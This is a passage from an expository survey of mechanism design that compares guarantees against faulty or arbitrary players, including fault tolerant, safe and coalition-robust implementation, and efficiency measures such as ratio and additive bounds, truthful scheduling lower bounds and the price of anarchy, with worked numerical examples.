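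Every agent, including those above the threshold, gets the same ε-differential privacy, which covers their valuations as well as their types. The guarantee gets stronger as the population grows, because ε falls. But ε only limits how much the outcome can reveal, and the resulting harm to agent i can still be as large as ε · v_i. With ε = 0.01, a reader with a valuation of 500 may lose up to 5 from the poll, ten times what the right magazine is worth to that reader. The mechanism doesn't compensate for this loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the agents who care most about privacy are better off for taking part.

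The designer also has to keep each agent's reaction secret, or the analysis of disclosure no longer applies. A seller of digital goods can do this with cryptography, but a town that requires residents to use the clinic matching their reports can't keep their reactions secret, because neighbours can see who goes into each clinic.

False reports do the most harm when they all point the same way. Suppose 100 non-participating readers, half of whom prefer each magazine, answer by tossing a coin. Their errors mostly cancel, and the margin between the two magazines typically moves by about 10 votes. If all 100 prefer A and name B, the margin moves by 200. The bound covers both cases because it allows for the worst possible reports, but the second is realistic when agents of one type tend to value privacy more. If embarrassment makes people value their privacy highly, most readers above the threshold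 will be fans of the embarrassing magazine.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that users who asked for less money for their data were on the whole younger, poorer and less educated, and more likely to click on advertisements. Older, richer and better-educated people would therefore be overrepresented among the non-participating agents. A designer choosing between two public services that these groups value differently could expect the errors to favour one service systematically. The loss would still be at most 2kΔ, but the same people would bear it each time.

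## Other guarantees against players who act arbitrarily

The 2kΔ bound on the damage from k false reports is useful only if k is small compared with the population. If five people choose something worth at most 1 to each of them, the bound allows a single false report to reduce the total value by 2 out of a possible 5. Small groups need protection that doesn't depend on each report having little weight. Unlike a seller's thousand customers, members of a small group often have the advantage of knowing one another's preferences, as the two women who came before Solomon did.

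### Faulty players whom nobody can identify

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) studies a designer who faces n players, of whom at most k are faulty. A faulty player may do anything, whether because they misunderstood the rules, want the mechanism to fail, or care about things the mechanism leaves out. Eliaz's example of the last kind is the Israeli Arab voters who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. An agent who misreports to protect their privacy also fits this description.

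The designer and the sound players know that at most k players are faulty, but they don't know who the faulty players are, how many there actually are or what they will do. The sound players also know everyone's preferences, but the designer does not.

In a k-fault tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's assigned action is a best reply whatever any k or fewer of the other players do, as long as the rest follow their assigned actions. With k = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1, where n is the number of players, each assigned action is dominant.

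Such an equilibrium does not by itself protect the outcome. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so it is fault tolerant for every k, but one faulty bidder who bids too much can still take the item from the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore adds a requirement on outcomes. The designer starts with a choice rule, which gives the right alternative or alternatives for every list of preferences. The mechanism's fault tolerant equilibria must lead to exactly those alternatives, and the outcome must still be one of them when any k players depart from equilibrium.

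### One flat and five applicants

One of Eliaz's mechanisms gives a single item to the person who values it most. Suppose a housing office has one flat and five applicants, Ada, Bo, Cy, Di and Eli, of whom at most one is faulty. Each wants the flat. Those who don't get it want it to go to the applicant who needs it most, and would rather it stay empty than go to anyone else. All five know that Ada needs it most, but the office doesn't.

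Each applicant names one person, and the office follows these rules:

- If at least four applicants name the same person, that person gets the flat.
- If exactly three name the same person, that person still gets it, unless the other two agree on somebody who is not one of those two. In that case, the person they name gets it.
- If the applicants are more divided, the flat normally stays empty. An applicant can still win it by naming themselves and correctly listing at least one other person who named them, provided that no rival has as large a group.

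Suppose all five plan to name Ada. One faulty player can't change the result, because four votes are enough. A sound player can't gain by joining the faulty one. If Eli names Cy by mistake, Di could give Cy the flat by also naming Cy, but Di would rather Ada had it. If Eli names Di, Di can't win, because two dissenters can't give the flat to one of themselves.

Now suppose all five plan to name Bo. If Eli is faulty and names Ada, Di does better by naming Ada too, since the two of them can then send the flat to Ada. Naming Bo is not always Di's best reply, so the false agreement is not a fault tolerant equilibrium.

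All five applicants naming Bo is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium, however, because if nobody is faulty, one dissenter leaves four votes for Bo and doesn't change the outcome. Eliaz argues that players are unlikely to settle on it, because each would have to know what the others predict about the faulty players, whereas naming Ada requires no predictions. He admits that this view is open to criticism, and applicants who are sure that nobody will be faulty have no reason to stop naming Bo.

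### Which choice rules qualify

The general mechanism has the same structure. Each player announces a list of everybody's preferences, an alternative and a whole number. If at least n − k players announce the same list and the same alternative, and the choice rule picks that alternative for that list, the designer carries it out. If exactly n − k − 1 do, the other k + 1 can overturn their choice by agreeing on another alternative, but only one that none of them would prefer if the majority's list were true. Dissenters therefore have nothing to gain when the majority is honest. In all other cases the player who announced the highest number chooses the outcome, which is the device that critics of virtual implementation found unnatural.

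Any group of k + 1 dissenters includes at least one non-faulty player, so faulty players can't overturn a decision alone. The majority of n − k − 1 must also outnumber the k + 1 dissenters, so Eliaz requires k < n/2 − 1, along with at least three players. The designer needs five players to tolerate one faulty player, seven to tolerate two, and 23 to tolerate ten.

Two properties of the choice rule are then enough:

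- No veto power: the rule picks any alternative that at least n − 1 players rank highest.
- k-monotonicity: if the rule picks c for one list of preferences but not for another, there is an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 players who all like c at least as much as b on the first list. At least one of them prefers b to c on the second list.

The dissenters come from the group in the second condition, and they ask for b. When k = 0, the condition reduces to Maskin's condition for ordinary Nash equilibrium.

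Some reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. Suppose there are three players, and the rule picks every alternative that somebody ranks first. Player 1 ranks a first, then b, and the other two rank b first, then a, so the rule picks both. If player 1 switches to ranking b first, the rule drops a. Only player 1's ranking of a and b has changed. For k = 1, the condition requires the group to include a second player who originally liked a at least as much as b, and there is none.

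Eliaz shows that no mechanism can implement dictatorship either with even one faulty player. In ordinary Nash equilibrium, a designer can implement it by asking the dictator to choose. But the dictator may be the faulty one, and the other players, who know what the dictator wants, may have no reason to reveal it.

For rules that do qualify, the result is exact, whereas in the magazine poll false answers can lose the publisher votes under any rule. In Eliaz's setting, everybody reports everybody's preferences, so the sound players' reports also describe the faulty players. In the poll, only the reader knows which magazine that reader prefers, so nobody else can correct a false answer. The method therefore suits a board or a group of business partners better than a seller's customers. Eliaz leaves the case of private information to future work.

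### Safe implementation

*Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) keeps ordinary Nash equilibrium but limits what can happen when players deviate from it. For each list of preferences, the designer specifies a set of acceptable alternatives, including the right ones. Every Nash equilibrium must lead to a right alternative, each right alternative must result from some equilibrium, and the outcome must remain acceptable when any k players deviate.

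In their version of the flat problem, a lone dissenter can make the office keep the flat empty. A false agreement on Bo then breaks down even if nobody expects a mistake, because Di would rather the flat stay empty than go to Bo. When everybody names Ada, nobody wants to dissent. The mechanism tolerates k faulty players for any k below n/2, so three applicants are enough to tolerate one. But if Di dissents by mistake, Ada may lose the flat. The office must find an empty flat acceptable, and for each possible winner it must accept at least one further alternative.

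The designer can't avoid this kind of loss by accepting only the right alternative. Suppose that, for some list of preferences, no single player can change the outcome by deviating from the equilibrium messages. Then no player can gain by deviating from those messages, whatever the preferences, so the same messages are an equilibrium for every other list and lead to the same alternative. A rule with one right alternative per list must therefore always pick the same one.

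More generally, the rule and the acceptable sets must be comonotonic. For a rule with one right alternative per list, suppose x is right on the first list, and compare x with the alternatives that are acceptable there. If every player who liked x at least as much as one of them still does so on the second list, two things must follow:

- The alternative x is right on the second list as well.
- Everything that was acceptable on the first list is acceptable on the second.

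The first requirement is always necessary, and the second is necessary when the acceptable sets are as small as possible. Together they are sufficient if there are at least three players, k < n/2, and the rule satisfies a stronger version of no veto power. That version holds automatically in the many economic problems where all but one of the players never share a favourite.

Gavan and Penta show what a competition authority may have to give up to meet the requirement. Three firms each have a monopoly in their own country, and firm 3 is deep in debt. The authority can keep the status quo, open the markets to competition, or let firm 3 go bankrupt and have the other two split its market and its debt. Only the firms know whether demand in firm 3's country is low, medium or high. The authority wants the status quo when demand is low and competition otherwise.

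When demand is high, all three firms prefer the status quo to competition, so they want to pretend that demand is low. The authority can prevent this with the bankruptcy plan, which some firm prefers to the status quo when demand is high but not when it is low. But if a firm can trigger the plan by exposing a lie, it can also trigger it by mistake when demand really is low. If bankruptcy is politically impossible at low demand, the authority has to give up the plan and accept the same outcome whether demand is low or high.

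In other settings the designer can guard against such players with almost no loss. Suppose at least three people trade two goods, and people of different types would exchange the goods at different rates. Then a small swap near any allocation appeals to one type but not to another, and the designer can use such swaps to expose lies. Gavan and Penta prove that the designer can keep the outcome within any chosen distance of the right allocation when fewer than half the players deviate, as long as the right allocation is never on the boundary of the feasible set. Their mechanism divides the permitted distance among the players who dissent, so each person has little influence even in a group of five.

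When players may have any preferences, a designer may be unable to keep even a modest promise, such as that nobody will get their least preferred alternative after a deviation. The designer can't keep this promise if every alternative is somebody's worst, which can happen when there are at least as many players as alternatives.

Neither safe implementation nor Eliaz's fault tolerant implementation implies the other. In an appendix, Gavan and Penta construct a three-player rule that a designer can implement in Eliaz's sense with k = 1 but not in ordinary Nash equilibrium, where k = 0. With k = 0, the players can settle on a bad equilibrium that the possibility of a faulty player would have ruled out. Gavan and Penta also give a four-player rule that can be implemented safely but not in Eliaz's sense. Safe implementation always becomes harder as k grows, while fault tolerant implementation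 can become easier.

Later work changes the assumptions about behaviour. According to Gavan and Penta, Shoukry added payments and assumed that players have some preference for the truth, and so obtained exact protection for rules that do vary. In *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, Chopra, Gavan and Penta (2025) allow players to randomize and find that a related condition, set-comonotonicity, is necessary and, under mild restrictions on preferences, almost sufficient.

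### Coalitions and arbitrary players together

In both approaches, each sound player looks for gains alone. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, also allow players to cooperate. Their equilibrium has to meet two requirements. No member of a coalition of up to c players may gain when the coalition deviates together, even if up to k other players act arbitrarily. And arbitrary behaviour by up to k players must not leave anyone who follows the equilibrium worse off. (Their own letters are k for the coalition and t for the arbitrary players.)

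Suppose five families each pay 100 towards a well that is worth 300 to each of them. If the builder needs all five payments and gives no refunds, no coalition gains by withholding payment, because its members would get 0 instead of 200. But one family that withholds for no good reason costs each of the others 300. If four payments are enough, one missing payment hurts nobody, but each family now gains by not paying when the others do. If four payments are enough and only families that pay may use the well, the equilibrium in which all five pay withstands both one arbitrary family and any coalition.

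Abraham and colleagues use this idea to find out when a group can manage without a trusted party. Suppose a game has such an equilibrium when a mediator collects the players' information and advises them. The players can reproduce it by exchanging private messages if

n > 3(c + k),

and they don't need to know one another's payoffs. With a single self-interested deviator and one arbitrary player, this takes seven players. Six are enough, by the weaker condition n > 2c + 3k, if the players know the payoffs and can jointly punish deviators with an outcome that is worse for everybody than the equilibrium.

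The factor of three comes from the need to hide information and still recover it when some people lie. To hide a number from any one person, a group can draw a random straight line that starts at that number and give each member a different later point on it. One point reveals nothing about where the line starts, but two points determine the line. If four people pool their points and one of them lies, three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the points. With three people and one liar, every pair of points lies on a line, so nobody can tell which line is the true one. To hide a number from any c + k people, the group uses a curve that takes c + k + 1 points to determine, and by the same argument it needs more than 3(c + k) people.

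These thresholds determine when a group can replace a mediator. They don't guarantee that the game with the mediator has a suitable equilibrium, and many games have none. When one exists, it protects the payoffs of the players who follow it, so it helps the designer only to the extent that the objective depends on those payoffs.

### What protection can cost

Some guarantees hold even if all the other players act arbitrarily. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that providing such guarantees can substantially worsen the outcome when honest participation costs money.

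Suppose 100 laboratories want to estimate the same average. Each measurement costs 0.01 and has a variance of 100, and each laboratory wants to minimise its penalty, which is its expected squared error plus its costs. A laboratory that works alone and takes N measurements has a penalty of 100/N + 0.01N, which reaches its minimum of 2 at N = 100. If each laboratory takes ten measurements and they pool the results, the error is 100/1,000 = 0.1 and each laboratory's cost is 0.1, so its penalty falls to 0.2. In general, with equal costs, pooling among n laboratories divides the penalty by √n.

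Pooling also invites cheating, because a laboratory can take no measurements, send in invented ones and still receive the shared estimate. Clinton and colleagues' mechanism compares each submission with the others' data and adds more noise to what the laboratory gets back the more the two differ. Collecting the recommended amount and reporting it truthfully is then a Nash equilibrium. With equal costs, the total penalty at this equilibrium is at most eight times the minimum, however many laboratories take part.

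A laboratory might want a stronger guarantee, that its strategy never leaves it worse off than working alone, whatever the others do. Clinton and colleagues prove that with such a strategy the laboratory's penalty is always at least half of what it would be alone, and that the same is true of any dominant strategy. The first result holds because the others may send nothing useful, and then the laboratory matches its result from working alone only if it takes the full 100 measurements. It has to decide how many to take before it sees the others' data, so measuring always adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to its penalty, which is half of the 2 it would have alone.

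For 100 laboratories, the total penalty is therefore at least 100 under such a guarantee, compared with 20 under honest pooling. With n laboratories, the ratio is at least √n/2, which is 50 for 10,000 laboratories. With more than 256 laboratories, the Nash mechanism is certain to have a lower total penalty than a mechanism with such a guarantee.

Even in a Nash equilibrium, the penalty can be large. When laboratories estimate several averages and their costs differ greatly, Clinton and colleagues find cases in which every Nash equilibrium of every mechanism has a total penalty of order √n times the lowest that honest laboratories could achieve without leaving anyone worse off than working alone.

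Dominant strategies are much easier to achieve in the earlier constructions because agents already know their types and can report them for free. A laboratory must pay for its information before it knows whether the others' contributions are worth anything.

### How the guarantees compare

| Guarantee | Arbitrary players | What sound players must know | Group size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
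| Participating agents (Nissim and colleagues) | At most k, a number the designer has to estimate | Their own types | Large | Approximate, with up to 2kΔ lost to false reports |
| Fault tolerant implementation (Eliaz) | At most k, a limit everybody knows | Everybody's preferences | At least 2k + 3 | Exact |
| Safe implementation (Gavan and Penta) | At most k, whom the players need not expect | Everybody's preferences | At least 3, and more than 2k | Exact if nobody deviates, otherwise acceptable |
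| Equilibrium robust to coalitions (Abraham and colleagues) | At most k, besides a coalition of up to c | Not the others' payoffs, if n > 3(c + k) | More than 3(c + k) to replace a mediator | Exact, with no loss to sound players |
| Protection against everyone else when pooling data (Clinton and colleagues) | Any number | Nothing about the others' behaviour | Any | Total penalty at least √n/2 times the minimum, with equal costs |

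A board of seven who know one another well can use Eliaz's mechanism and tolerate two faulty members. A town of 100,000 can't ask each resident to list everybody's preferences, but one resident's report has little effect, so the town can rely on the approximate guarantees. Two hundred strangers are harder to protect because they don't know enough about one another for the exact methods, and the general approximate bounds are too loose for a group of that size. Virtual implementation works for small groups with private information, but it assumes that every player acts sensibly.

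## How efficiency is measured and what has been achieved

The bound on the damage from k false reports is a number of units, 2kΔ, while the laboratories' loss from insisting on protection is a multiple of the smallest possible penalty. To compare two mechanisms, a designer has to express both guarantees in the same form. This requires several choices, each of which can change which mechanism looks better.

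### Choices behind an efficiency claim

The usual benchmark is opt(t), the optimal value of the objective, which a designer could reach only by knowing the types. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, generally uses a different benchmark, the mechanism that performs best on the distribution of agents' types while respecting their incentives. This separates the loss caused by not knowing the distribution from the loss caused by incentives.

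Suppose a seller has one item and one buyer, and doesn't know which of two markets the buyer comes from. In the mixed market, the buyer values the item at 2 with probability 0.3 and at 1 otherwise. In the rich market, the buyer always values it at 2. A price of 1 earns 1 in either market, while a price of 2 earns 0.6 on average in the mixed market and 2 in the rich one.

A seller who knew the buyer's value would earn 1.3 on average in the mixed market and 2 in the rich one. A price of 1 earns at least 50% of this benchmark, while a price of 2 may earn as little as 46%. A seller who knew the market but not the buyer's value would earn 1 in the mixed market and 2 in the rich one. A price of 1 still guarantees only 50% of this second benchmark, but a price of 2 guarantees 60%.

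Designers also have to decide whether to state the loss as a difference or as a ratio. Hartline illustrates this with a buyer whose value is between 1 and 100 and a seller who may randomize the price. The rule with the best guaranteed ratio posts a price of 1 with probability 0.178 and otherwise draws a price p with density 0.178/p. Against a buyer with value v, it earns on average 0.178 plus the integral of p · (0.178/p) from 1 to v, which is 0.178v, the same share of every buyer's value. The rule with the smallest maximum loss draws prices between 36.8 and 100 with density 1/p. It earns on average v − 36.8 from buyers with values above 36.8 and nothing from the others.

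| Rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of opt | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always post 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Best guaranteed ratio | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| Smallest maximum loss | 0 | 0% | 37 |

An additive bound is uninformative when opt is small. With 1,000 buyers and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism comes within about 230 units of opt with probability 99% if the reports are honest. When opt is 600, this guarantees about 370, compared with 150 from a mechanism that always earns a quarter of opt. When opt is 200, the additive bound guarantees nothing, while the other mechanism still earns 50. A ratio can make a small loss look large. If one buyer values the good at 1 and nobody else wants it, a seller who earns nothing has achieved 0% of opt but lost only one unit.

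Critics also point out that ratios depend on where zero lies. Earning 1 out of a possible 2 gives a ratio of 50%, but adding a fixed subsidy of 8 to both figures raises it to 90% without changing anyone's behaviour. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning in his applications, such as no sale.

A guarantee may hold on average or with high probability. Suppose all 1,000 buyers have the high value. The two-price seller who uses the commitment mechanism 6% of the time then loses nothing with probability 97% and 500 with probability 3%, for an average loss of 15. A rule that always lost 12 would be better on average, but worse for a seller who ignores the unluckiest 5% of cases.

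Averaging over types can also reverse the ranking of two mechanisms. If each of the 1,000 buyers has the high value with probability 0.4, a seller who always posts a price of 0.5 loses almost nothing on average, while the lottery with ε = 0.06 and q = 0.037 loses about 6.5. But if all the buyers have the high value, the fixed price loses 500 and the lottery loses less than 10.

Finally, the guarantee may cover every equilibrium or only honest play. A first-price auction sometimes fails to give the item to the bidder who values it most, while a second-price auction always does if everyone is honest. However, the second-price auction also has equilibria that lose the whole value. Palazzotto and Cristi (2026) report in *At What Cost?* that Jin and Lu showed that, when bidders' values are independent, every equilibrium of the first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of the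 largest possible expected value.

Getting the right result in every equilibrium can be much harder than getting it in one. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies a village that wants to give an item, without payments, to the person who values it most. Villagers know their own values and their neighbours', and all of them benefit somewhat if the item goes to someone who values it more. If nobody is isolated, some mechanism has an honest ex post equilibrium that gives the item to the right person. At least two villagers must know everybody for a mechanism to do this in every equilibrium, whatever the villagers believe about each other. Ten people who live in a row and know only their next-door neighbours meet the first condition but not the second.

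### Pricing a digital good

Pai and Roth compare two results for a seller of a digital good. A truthful mechanism by Balcan and colleagues loses revenue of order √n, while the exponential mechanism loses order (log n)/ε but is only approximately truthful.

Truthful mechanisms that post one price for everybody have to ignore the reports, as the two-price example showed. A seller who may charge different buyers different prices can do better. The simplest way is the random sampling auction, which splits the buyers at random into two groups, calculates the best price for each group from its reports, and offers that price to the other group. No buyer's report affects the price that buyer faces, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy.

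Suppose 500 of 1,000 buyers have the high value, and the split puts 258 of them in one group and 242 in the other. The best price for the first group is 1, so the second group faces that price and pays 242. The best price for the second group is 0.5, so the first group faces that price and pays 250. The seller earns 492 instead of 500. The loss comes from chance differences between the groups, which grow like √n. With these two prices, the average loss is at most about 8 for 1,000 buyers and about 80 for 100,000.

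*On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (2013) measures the random sampling auction by the ratio of its revenue to the benchmark opt. In one family of examples, the auction earns at least half of opt, apart from a term that halves with each additional buyer.

The exponential mechanism's advantage depends on how large a gain from lying buyers will ignore. Leaving constants aside, its loss of (log n)/ε is below the √n loss of exact truthfulness only if ε is above (log n)/√n, which is about 0.014 for a million buyers. A seller who thinks buyers would lie for less than that does better with an exactly truthful mechanism. Pai and Roth suggest setting ε to 1/log n, so that the incentive to lie disappears as the market grows. The loss is then of order (log n)², or about 190 for a million buyers, so the result is useful only if opt is well above that.

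The table adds the lottery of Nissim and colleagues and the version for agents who care about privacy. Its last column gives the largest expected loss for prices of 0.5 and 1, values of 0.7 and 1.2, and 100,000 buyers. These losses are calculated directly, and the general bounds are much higher.

| Mechanism | Incentive to report honestly | Further assumptions | Order of the total loss | Loss in the example |
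|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Dominant | Two groups may face different prices | √n | 80 |
| Exponential mechanism | A lie gains at most 2ε | Buyers forgo small gains | (log n)/ε | 5.6 for ε = 0.1, if reports are honest |
| Lottery with a commitment mechanism | Strictly dominant | m possible prices; the seller can hold buyers to their reports | m√(n log n) | 95 |
| Privacy-aware lottery | Strictly dominant for buyers with v_i up to n^α | As for the lottery; at most n^α buyers have higher valuations; only the price becomes public | m · n^((1+α)/2) · √(log n) | 1,700 for a threshold of 10 |

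The exponential mechanism has by far the smallest loss if buyers are honest, but buyers with high values do better by reporting low ones, and the loss can then reach 50,000.

The lottery loses slightly more than random sampling and requires the power to refuse a sale, but it offers everybody the same price and works for objectives other than revenue. Unlike the lottery, Balcan and colleagues' mechanism doesn't need a finite list of prices. The privacy-aware lottery loses about 18 times as much as the ordinary one, but buyers with privacy valuations up to 10 still report truthfully even though the price reveals something about them.

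### Placing facilities

Research on placing facilities without payments mostly states its results as ratios. For example, placing two sites at the leftmost and rightmost reported locations is truthful, because the outermost residents travel no distance and those in between can only move a site further away from themselves. Suppose one resident lives at 0, another at 1, and 998 at 0.1. This rule makes them travel 99.8 in total, while sites at 0.1 and 1 would reduce the total to 0.1. The ratio of these totals is 998.

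Randomizing helps a great deal. A truthful mechanism that Nissim and colleagues cite keeps the expected total distance to at most 4 times the minimum for two facilities. It puts one facility at a random resident's home and the other at a second resident's home, chosen with probability proportional to its distance from the first. In the example, the first facility almost certainly goes to 0.1. The second then goes to 1 with probability 90% and to 0 otherwise, so the expected total is about 0.18.

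| Problem | Guarantee | Incentives and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One facility, total distance | Exact | Dominant; median of the reports |
| One facility, longest journey | At most 2 times the minimum | Dominant; no randomization |
| Two facilities, total distance | At most 4 times the minimum | Dominant; randomization |
| Three facilities, total distance | At most 6 times the minimum | Dominant; no imposition |
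| K facilities on a grid with steps of 1/m | Loss per resident of order m√((log n)/n) | Strictly dominant; rare imposition |
| K facilities anywhere on the street | Loss per resident of order (log n)/n^(1/3) | Residents avoid dominated reports; rare imposition |

Nissim and colleagues describe their additive bounds as much better than the factor of 4, but the comparison depends on how far residents would have to travel under the best plan. Consider three facilities and a million residents spread evenly over eleven points on the street. The smallest possible average distance is about 0.09. Jia's factor of 6 allows an average of up to 0.55, while the additive bound of 0.08 allows at most 0.17. But if everybody lives at one of three points, the minimum is zero, so a mechanism with any finite ratio has to build at exactly those three points, while the additive bound still allows an average of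 0.08. With a factor of 6 and an additive bound of 0.08, the additive guarantee is better whenever the smallest possible average distance is above 0.016.

The ratio mechanisms give the same guarantee for any population size, but the additive bounds are useless when the population is small.

### What truthfulness costs: scheduling

Upper bounds on the loss don't show whether a better mechanism exists. In 1999, Nisan and Ronen proposed a problem for measuring how much requiring truthfulness alone worsens the outcome, even with unlimited computing power. Several jobs have to be divided among n machines, each owned by a different firm. Only the firm knows how long each job would take on its machine. The designer can pay the firms, and each firm wants to maximise its payment minus the time its machine spends working. The designer wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine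 finishes.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gives each job to the firm that reports the shortest time and pays that firm the second-shortest reported time. This minimises the total working time, but it can put every job on one machine. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example with as many jobs as machines, where every job takes 1 hour on the same machine and slightly longer on any other. With ten machines, the mechanism finishes after 10 hours, when just over 1 would be enough. With n machines, it never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule, because its finishing time is at most its total working time, which is no more than the best schedule's total, and that total is at most n times the best schedule's finishing time.

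Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio better than n. A case with two firms, each with one machine, and three jobs shows where a lower bound comes from. The other firm's reports determine what a firm would be paid for each possible set of jobs. A truthful mechanism must give the firm the set it likes best at those payments, since otherwise it could gain by misreporting. If the firm's times fall on the jobs it has and rise on the jobs it doesn't have, its current set becomes more attractive compared with every other set at those payments, so it keeps exactly the same jobs.

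Let each of the three jobs take 1 hour on either machine. There are two possibilities:

- Machine A gets one job and machine B gets two. Reduce A's time on its own job to almost nothing and raise its times on the others very slightly. The allocation stays the same, so B still works for 2 hours. The best schedule would give A one of B's jobs and finish after about 1 hour.
- Machine B gets all three jobs. Reduce B's time on one of them to almost nothing and on the other two very slightly. B still gets all three and works for about 2 hours, although A could take one job and both machines would finish after about 1 hour.

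Either way, the mechanism takes about twice as long as necessary. For many machines, about two decades of work raised this lower bound only from 2 to 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

Randomized mechanisms could still have done much better, since the best general lower bound for them was only 2 − 1/n. In *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (September 2026), Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved a lower bound of about 0.086(n − 1) for mechanisms that draw one truthful rule from a discrete distribution.

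Two months later, three papers proved that even a mechanism that is truthful only on average over its own randomness can't guarantee a ratio below (n + 1)/2. The papers are *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* by Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), and one by Li. Li also constructed a mechanism that achieves exactly (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines. With ten machines, the best ratio a truthful mechanism can guarantee is therefore 10 without randomization and 5.5 with it.

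The number (n + 1)/2 comes from an example with n machines. One machine, the hub, is the only one that can do a certain job in reasonable time. For each of the other machines, there is one further job that only it and the hub can do. Every job takes 1 hour, so the best schedule gives each shared job to the other machine and finishes after 1 hour. But if a mechanism assigns each shared job separately, the hub and the other machine seem equally suitable, and the hub gets the job with probability 1/2. The hub's expected working time is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

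The hard part of the proofs is to show that considering all the jobs together, and so detecting that the hub has too much to do, doesn't help a mechanism. In Li's version, any truthful family of mechanisms with a finite guarantee can be turned into another with the same guarantee, in which a machine's chance of getting a job depends only on the times for that job.

Li finds that the best possible ratio is about 1.506 for two machines and exactly 2 for three. The best ratios for four, five and six machines are still unknown, though the ratio for four lies between 2.5 and 3.

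The loss is much smaller when types are simpler. If machines differ only in speed, so that a single private number describes each firm, a truthful mechanism can reach the optimum exactly. The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. According to the September paper by Anastasiadis and colleagues, Daskalakis and Weinberg found a mechanism for known distributions whose expected makespan is at most twice that of the best truthful mechanism. This result compares truthful mechanisms only with each other, so the mechanism's makespan could still be far above the optimum.

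The general constructions based on limited influence don't help with scheduling. The makespan depends on the busiest machine, so one firm's type can change it completely.

### Efficiency without truthful reports

Designers can also stop requiring truthful reports and ask how bad an equilibrium can get. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the objective's optimal value to its value in the worst equilibrium, or the inverse when the designer wants to minimize the objective. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999.

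Equilibria of the first-price auction are hard to calculate, even for two bidders whose values come from different ranges. Hartline gives a bound that avoids the calculation. Suppose the bidder with the highest value values the item at v, and let B be the highest bid by anyone else, which may be random. One option for this bidder is to bid v/2, which wins and gains v/2 whenever B is below v/2. Since equilibrium bidding must do at least as well,

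u ≥ (v/2) · Pr[B < v/2],

where u is the bidder's expected utility. The average of B also satisfies

E[B] ≥ (v/2) · Pr[B ≥ v/2].

Adding the two gives u + E[B] ≥ v/2. The seller's revenue is the highest bid, so it is at least B. The total value that the auction creates equals the revenue plus all the bidders' utilities, so in every equilibrium it is at least v/2, which is half of the optimum.

These are called smoothness arguments. They consider a deviation that each bidder could make without knowing the others' bids, and use the seller's revenue to bound whatever the bidder fails to gain from it. A better choice of deviation raises the efficiency bound from 50% to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The 63% bound also holds when a seller runs many first-price auctions at the same time, as restated in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026). Finding the exact figure for a single item,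 86%, required analyzing the equilibria directly.

The argument fails for procurement, where the lowest bid wins, because a supplier can ask for any amount. Palazzotto and Cristi consider suppliers with fixed costs. If one supplier has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 100, there are equilibria in which both ask for millions. The difference in their costs then hardly matters, and each wins about half the time. The average cost of the work is about 50 instead of 1, and raising the second supplier's cost can make the ratio between these arbitrarily large. If the buyer rejects bids above 100, the worst ratio for costs between 1 and 100 is about 14. If the buyer also has an outside option that costs 100, lowering the cap to about 27 reduces the ratio to roughly 4.

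Selling several items together can also produce very inefficient equilibria. In an example from Hartline, 100 people each value a different plot of land at 1, and two developers each value the full set of 100 plots at 1. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. If both developers bid 1 and everyone else bids 0, no bidder can gain by changing only their own bid, and the auction creates a value of 1 instead of 100.

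A cruder rule has a better guarantee. It ranks bids by the amount offered divided by the square root of the number of plots requested, then accepts each in turn if its plots are still free. Every equilibrium under this rule achieves at least 6.3% of the optimum. If everyone bid their true value, however, the original rule would always find the best allocation, while the cruder one might not.

Mechanisms that don't require truthful reports can offer a guarantee where truthful mechanisms have none. Suppose a seller has an item that costs c to give up, and a buyer values it at v. The designer doesn't know how c and v are distributed and can't subsidise the trade. In the random-proposer mechanism, a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer does at least as well as under any other mechanism, including the best one for the actual distributions. Each trader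 proposes half the time, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of that best mechanism's expected gains from trade.

No truthful mechanism can guarantee a fixed positive share of the gains from trade. Suppose that trade happens with probability at least ρ whenever the buyer's value v is above the seller's cost c, and consider a pair for which the probability is exactly ρ. The buyer could claim a value just above c, still trade with probability at least ρ, and pay on average no more than the claimed value per trade. The buyer must therefore gain at least ρ(v − c) by reporting honestly, and by the same reasoning so must the seller. But the expected gain from their trade is only ρ(v − c) in total, so ρ must be zero.

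This result is consistent with the revelation principle. To turn the random-proposer mechanism into a direct one, the designer would have to compute the traders' offers, which depend on distributions that only the traders know.

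## How often people report truthfully when it is in their interest

The guarantee for participating agents assumes that people report truthfully whenever a false report would make them worse off. Anyone who misreports anyway adds to k, the number of false reports the designer must allow for. Economists have measured how often people misreport in this way, mostly in auctions and in systems that match applicants to places in education or training.

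### Bidding above one's value

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter decides what the item is worth to each participant and pays the winner that sum. The experimenter therefore knows every true type and can spot every false report.

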